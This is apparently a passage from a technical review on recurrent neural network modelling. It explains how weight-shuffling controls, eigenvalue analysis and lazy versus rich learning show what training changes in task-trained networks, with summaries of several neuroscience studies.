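A small example shows what shuffling does to a learned change. Take 256 tanh units and draw $W_0$ with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives a spectral radius of about 0.8. Let $v$ be a pattern with +1 for half of the units and −1 for the other half, and set

$$\Delta W = \frac{1.5}{256}\, v v^\top.$$

This matrix has rank one and a single nonzero eigenvalue, 1.5. Adding it raises or lowers each weight by only 0.006, about an eighth of the weights' standard deviation.

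Without input, the network follows $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1})$. With $W_0$ alone, any activity dies away. Because 1.5 is above 1, adding $\Delta W$ makes activity along $v$ grow until tanh limits it. Let $m$ now be the average of $v_i h_i$ over the units. Without $W_0$, $m$ would settle at ±0.86, where $m = \tanh(1.5\,m)$. $W_0$ adds a different amount to each unit's input, which moves the two states to about ±0.67, according to an averaging calculation for large networks. Both states are stable, so the network can store one bit.

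Permuting all 65,536 entries of $W$ leaves the distribution of weights exactly the same but removes the large eigenvalue, so the spectral radius is again about 0.8. Whatever state the network starts in, its activity shrinks to about 1 per cent of its initial level within roughly 20 steps, and the memory is lost.

The memory would, however, survive shuffling if $v$ were +1 for every unit. $\Delta W$ would then add 0.006 to every weight, which no permutation could remove, so the shuffled matrix would keep an eigenvalue near 1.5. Because of such cases, it is worth computing the eigenvalues of a shuffled matrix before drawing conclusions from it.

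### What each weight control preserves

| Control | What it preserves | What it destroys | Two stable states in the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute all entries | the values of the weights | their whole arrangement | no |
| Permute within rows | each unit's set of incoming weights, and their total | which unit each weight comes from | no |
| Match the spectrum by a random rotation | every eigenvalue | the individual weights, and their fit to the input and readout | yes, along a new direction |
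| Keep $W_0$, remove $\Delta W$ | the random start | the learned change | no |
| Keep $\Delta W$, redraw $W_0$ | the learned change | its fit to the random start | yes |

The rotation replaces $W$ with $QWQ^{-1}$, where $Q$ is a random orthogonal matrix. The input weights and readout still point along the old directions, so the experimenter has to refit them before testing performance. Matching only the spectral radius is not enough, because scaling the shuffled matrix in the example up to a radius of 1.5 would enlarge all its eigenvalues by the same factor, and a large random network with that gain is chaotic.

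The last two controls separate $W_0$ from $\Delta W$, and running them together gives a two-by-two design like the one for shuffled input. In the example, $\Delta W$ is unrelated to $W_0$, so redrawing $W_0$ doesn't hurt performance. The networks that Schuessler and colleagues trained performed badly when $W_0$ was redrawn, because training had fitted the two parts to each other.

Other shuffles preserve features that a full permutation would destroy. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) permutes weights only among existing connections, which keeps the wiring diagram, and adds controls with random wiring or preserved signs. *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* shuffles each of three recurrent matrices separately, so excitatory cells stay excitatory and inhibitory cells stay inhibitory. It uses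 200 permutations and fits a new decoder to the shuffled networks' activity.

Using many shuffles matters because their results can differ widely. *Constructing neural network models from brain data reveals representational transformations* describes a model whose connections came from brain recordings rather than training. Across 1,000 shuffles of its input connections, accuracy averaged about 51 per cent, close to chance, but varied greatly between shuffles.

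### What a collapse after shuffling shows

Laje and Buonomano took one of the networks they had trained to follow a stable two-second trajectory and shuffled its weights among the existing connections. The stability disappeared. Training had raised the median absolute weight from 0.136 to 0.147 across their ten networks. The shuffled network kept its larger weights, so their size alone could not explain the stability.

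That result is useful, but it was almost certain in advance. The networks were already chaotic at their starting gain of 1.8, and training made the weights larger. If all the weights grew in the same proportion as the median, a shuffled network would be a random network with a gain of about 1.95. Shuffling the weights should therefore restore chaos.

A shuffle can also disrupt a network in ways that have little to do with the task. In *Dynamic stability of sequential stimulus representations in adapting neuronal networks*, shuffling the learned weights of a spiking network reduced its ability to distinguish stimuli to chance. But the shuffled network also had more synchronous activity, perhaps because some neurons had lost inhibition and fired too much. The poor performance could reflect this general instability as well as the loss of learned information about the stimuli.

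How much a shuffle changes the weights also matters. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) tested shuffles on feedforward image classifiers, using weights from early in training as a new starting point. Weights permuted across the whole network or within layers did no better than the original random weights. Permuting within smaller groups did slightly less damage, but it also changed the weights less. Exchanging only weights of the same sign also reduced the damage, especially later in training, so the signs held part of what the network had learned.

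Even a task-specific collapse does not show that the network needed the observed trajectories. In the example with two stable states, a brief input also sets off a fading pattern in the random part of the network. Shuffling would destroy this pattern along with the memory, even though the memory never depended on it. To test whether a trajectory is necessary, an experimenter can shuffle the weights, retrain the network and check whether the same trajectory returns.

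*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports a pilot experiment along these lines. The researchers built networks from the wiring of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading, shuffled some of the wiring, and then trained the connection strengths. Over 40 steps, the most heavily shuffled networks held a heading as accurately as those with the real wiring. The states formed a ring in all four networks with real wiring that learned the task. Activity in the 12 shuffled networks also lay almost entirely in two dimensions, but none of them had a ring by the same test, so holding a heading for 40 steps did not require one.

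The trained networks were also very sensitive to the overall strength of their weights. Scaling every weight up or down by 1 per cent, whichever was worse, raised the median error from 3.0° to 21.1°. A shuffle that slightly weakened or strengthened the feedback could do as much damage, so a large error after shuffling does not mean that the shuffle removed most of what the network had learned.

### Trajectories and fixed points after shuffling

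Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, used shuffled weights to separate the effects of training from those of the activation function. They trained networks of 100 ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units on three tasks, including a context-dependent decision. Half of the networks had to obey a biological constraint that each unit either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. For each task, they took the 50 best networks from each of the six resulting groups and made a shuffled copy of every one, giving 600 networks. The shuffle permuted each unit's input weights and its outgoing recurrent weights, except its connection to itself.

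The trained networks' trajectories clustered by activation function, with the tanh networks furthest from the rest. In the context-dependent task, Tolmachev and Engel also saw these differences in the shuffled copies and in randomly initialised networks, but training made the differences larger. The positions of the fixed points also separated the trained groups. In shuffled and random networks, the fixed points largely failed to distinguish the groups because they mostly reflected inputs shared by all the networks. The differences between fixed points therefore depended mainly on training, a dependence that the survey in the section on context-dependent integration did not test.

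The randomly initialised networks were unusual, however. Without the biological constraint, the mean of their initial recurrent weights was ten times the standard deviation, so nearly all the weights had about the same value. Such a weight matrix is close to rank one, and a network with it has much less varied activity than an ordinary random network.

Tolmachev and Engel also found that the trained networks worked differently depending on their activation function. They fitted a circuit of eight units to each network's activity and output. In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context signal inhibited the units that carried the irrelevant input. In the tanh networks, it pushed those units into the flat part of their response curve, where further input had no effect. If so, a very strong irrelevant input should sway the decisions of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks,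 and simulations confirmed this.

### Learning that barely changes the activity

An untrained network can resemble a trained one even when training was essential to performance. Suppose a readout adds up 1,000 units with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. If training shifts each unit's activity by 0.01 in the direction of its readout weight, the output changes by

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.$$

If the units' activity is typically around 0.5, this shift is only 2 per cent. The hidden states would look the same before and after training, both in a plot and by most measures of similarity, but the output could have gone from wrong to right.

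A network can solve a task through *lazy* learning, in which its internal activity stays close to where it started, or *rich* learning, in which it reorganises that activity around the task. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) illustrates the difference with a feedforward network. When the initial weights were large, the weights into the hidden layer hardly changed, and the network learned mostly by changing its readout. When the initial weights were small, all the weights changed substantially, and learning was much slower.

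The structure of a recurrent network's initial weights affects how it learns, as does their size. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues (2024) found richer learning with low-rank initial recurrent weights and lazier learning with high-rank ones. The 2025 study confirmed this with a measure of how easily a linear readout can separate the categories in a task. Networks with low-rank initial weights scored lower before training and improved more. Two experimenters who train networks on the same task could therefore draw different conclusions from an untrained control just because they chose different initial weights.

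When trained and untrained networks look alike, removing the learned weight change $\Delta W$ and measuring how much performance drops would show how much that change matters. Laje and Buonomano's networks are an extreme case of this similarity because they were trained to reproduce their own untrained trajectories. A single run without noise looks much the same before and after training, and only repeated runs from different starting states show the new stability.

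### Aligned and oblique dynamics

A related distinction concerns how much of the activity reaches the output. If $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ the readout vector, the size of the output is

$$|z| = \rho\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert,$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely the two vectors line up. In *aligned* networks $\rho$ is large, and the directions in which activity varies most also drive the output. In *oblique* networks $\rho$ is small, and most of the activity is nearly perpendicular to the readout.

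The size of the readout weights largely determines which kind develops. In a network of 256 units with a typical activity of 0.5, $\lVert h\rVert$ is 8. If the task requires an output of 1, $\rho$ has to be only 0.22 with PyTorch's default readout, which has a length of about 0.58, but 0.83 with a readout of length 0.15. Only the smaller readout forces the network to organise its strongest activity around the output.

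In an oblique network, the first few principal components may consist mostly of activity that the readout ignores. They could closely match those of an untrained network while the learned part lies in weaker components, so comparing only the first few could miss what was learned. An experimenter should therefore also compare the activity along the readout direction.

*Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work linked lazy learning to oblique dynamics and rich learning to aligned dynamics. But a network trained with noise can reorganise its activity considerably and still end up oblique, so the two distinctions are not identical. Many networks fall in between, as Tolmachev and Engel found for theirs.

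### When learning moves an eigenvalue

Bordelon and colleagues worked out when a linear network learns lazily and when it has to reorganise. Their networks received white noise and had to output a running total in which old input decays at a rate $c$. To do this with a single mode, a network needs an eigenvalue at $1 - c$. The eigenvalues of the random starting matrix fill a disc centred on zero whose radius is the gain $g$.

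When the initial weights were small, one eigenvalue left the disc during training and moved to the required value, while the rest stayed almost still. In one example, the gain was 0.2 and the target eigenvalue 0.8. In another, the gain was 0.98 and the target 0.7, which was already inside the disc. The network learned that task without any visible movement of its eigenvalues, by combining modes that it already had. For very large networks, the researchers proved that lazy learning can solve the task exactly when

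$$1 - g < c < 1 + g,$$

which means that the target eigenvalue lies inside the disc. This also indicates when a reservoir with a well-chosen gain should do as well as a network with trained recurrent weights.

The number of dimensions would be a poor measure of learning in these networks, even when learning was rich. Bordelon and colleagues note that the activity was roughly one-dimensional both before and after training from small weights. Training changed its direction from that of the input weights to halfway between the initial input and readout vectors. The final direction therefore came from the random start, although the eigenvalue along it was learned.

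Noise inside the network can change this direction. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, extended the model to noise that is stronger along some directions than others. In their theory, the input and readout weights grow fastest along the least noisy directions, and the learned recurrent weights follow the same directions. For example, if the leak and the target forgetting rate are both 1, the weights initially grow at a rate of 0.50 along a noiseless direction and 0.31 along a direction with a noise variance of 1. If the two components started out equal, the noiseless one would be about seven times as large after 10 units of learning time. Two trained networks may therefore learn the same direction because they have the same noise, even if the task does not favour it. If the noise is strong enough and the weights cannot grow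 freely, the best solution is to produce no output.

*Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to nonlinear networks, using a parameter that sets how much training reorganises the recurrent weights, from a reservoir to rich learning. In one task, networks learned to produce a single period of a sine wave without any input. All of them fitted that period well, but when they kept running past it, those with little reorganisation became chaotic, while those with enough settled into a stable cycle.

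The number of dimensions was again a poor guide, because in high-gain networks it first rose and then fell as the recurrent weights became more organised. A comparison with an untrained network could therefore show an increase or a decrease, depending on how strongly the weights had been reorganised.

Clark and colleagues then trained networks of 1,024 units to reproduce the activity of eight muscles during a monkey's reaching movements. Several eigenvalues moved out of the random disc. Removing one of these could greatly increase the error, especially if it corresponded to an oscillation, but removing one from inside the disc made almost no difference. They removed only one eigenvalue at a time, whereas Schuessler and colleagues had rearranged the whole of $W_0$, so this result does not show that the random part was dispensable.

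The researchers also compared the networks with recordings from the monkey's motor cortex. Reservoirs reproduced the muscle activity accurately but matched the neural recordings poorly. A small amount of reorganisation improved the match considerably. More reorganisation did not improve it further and sometimes made it worse, by an amount that depended on the similarity measure.
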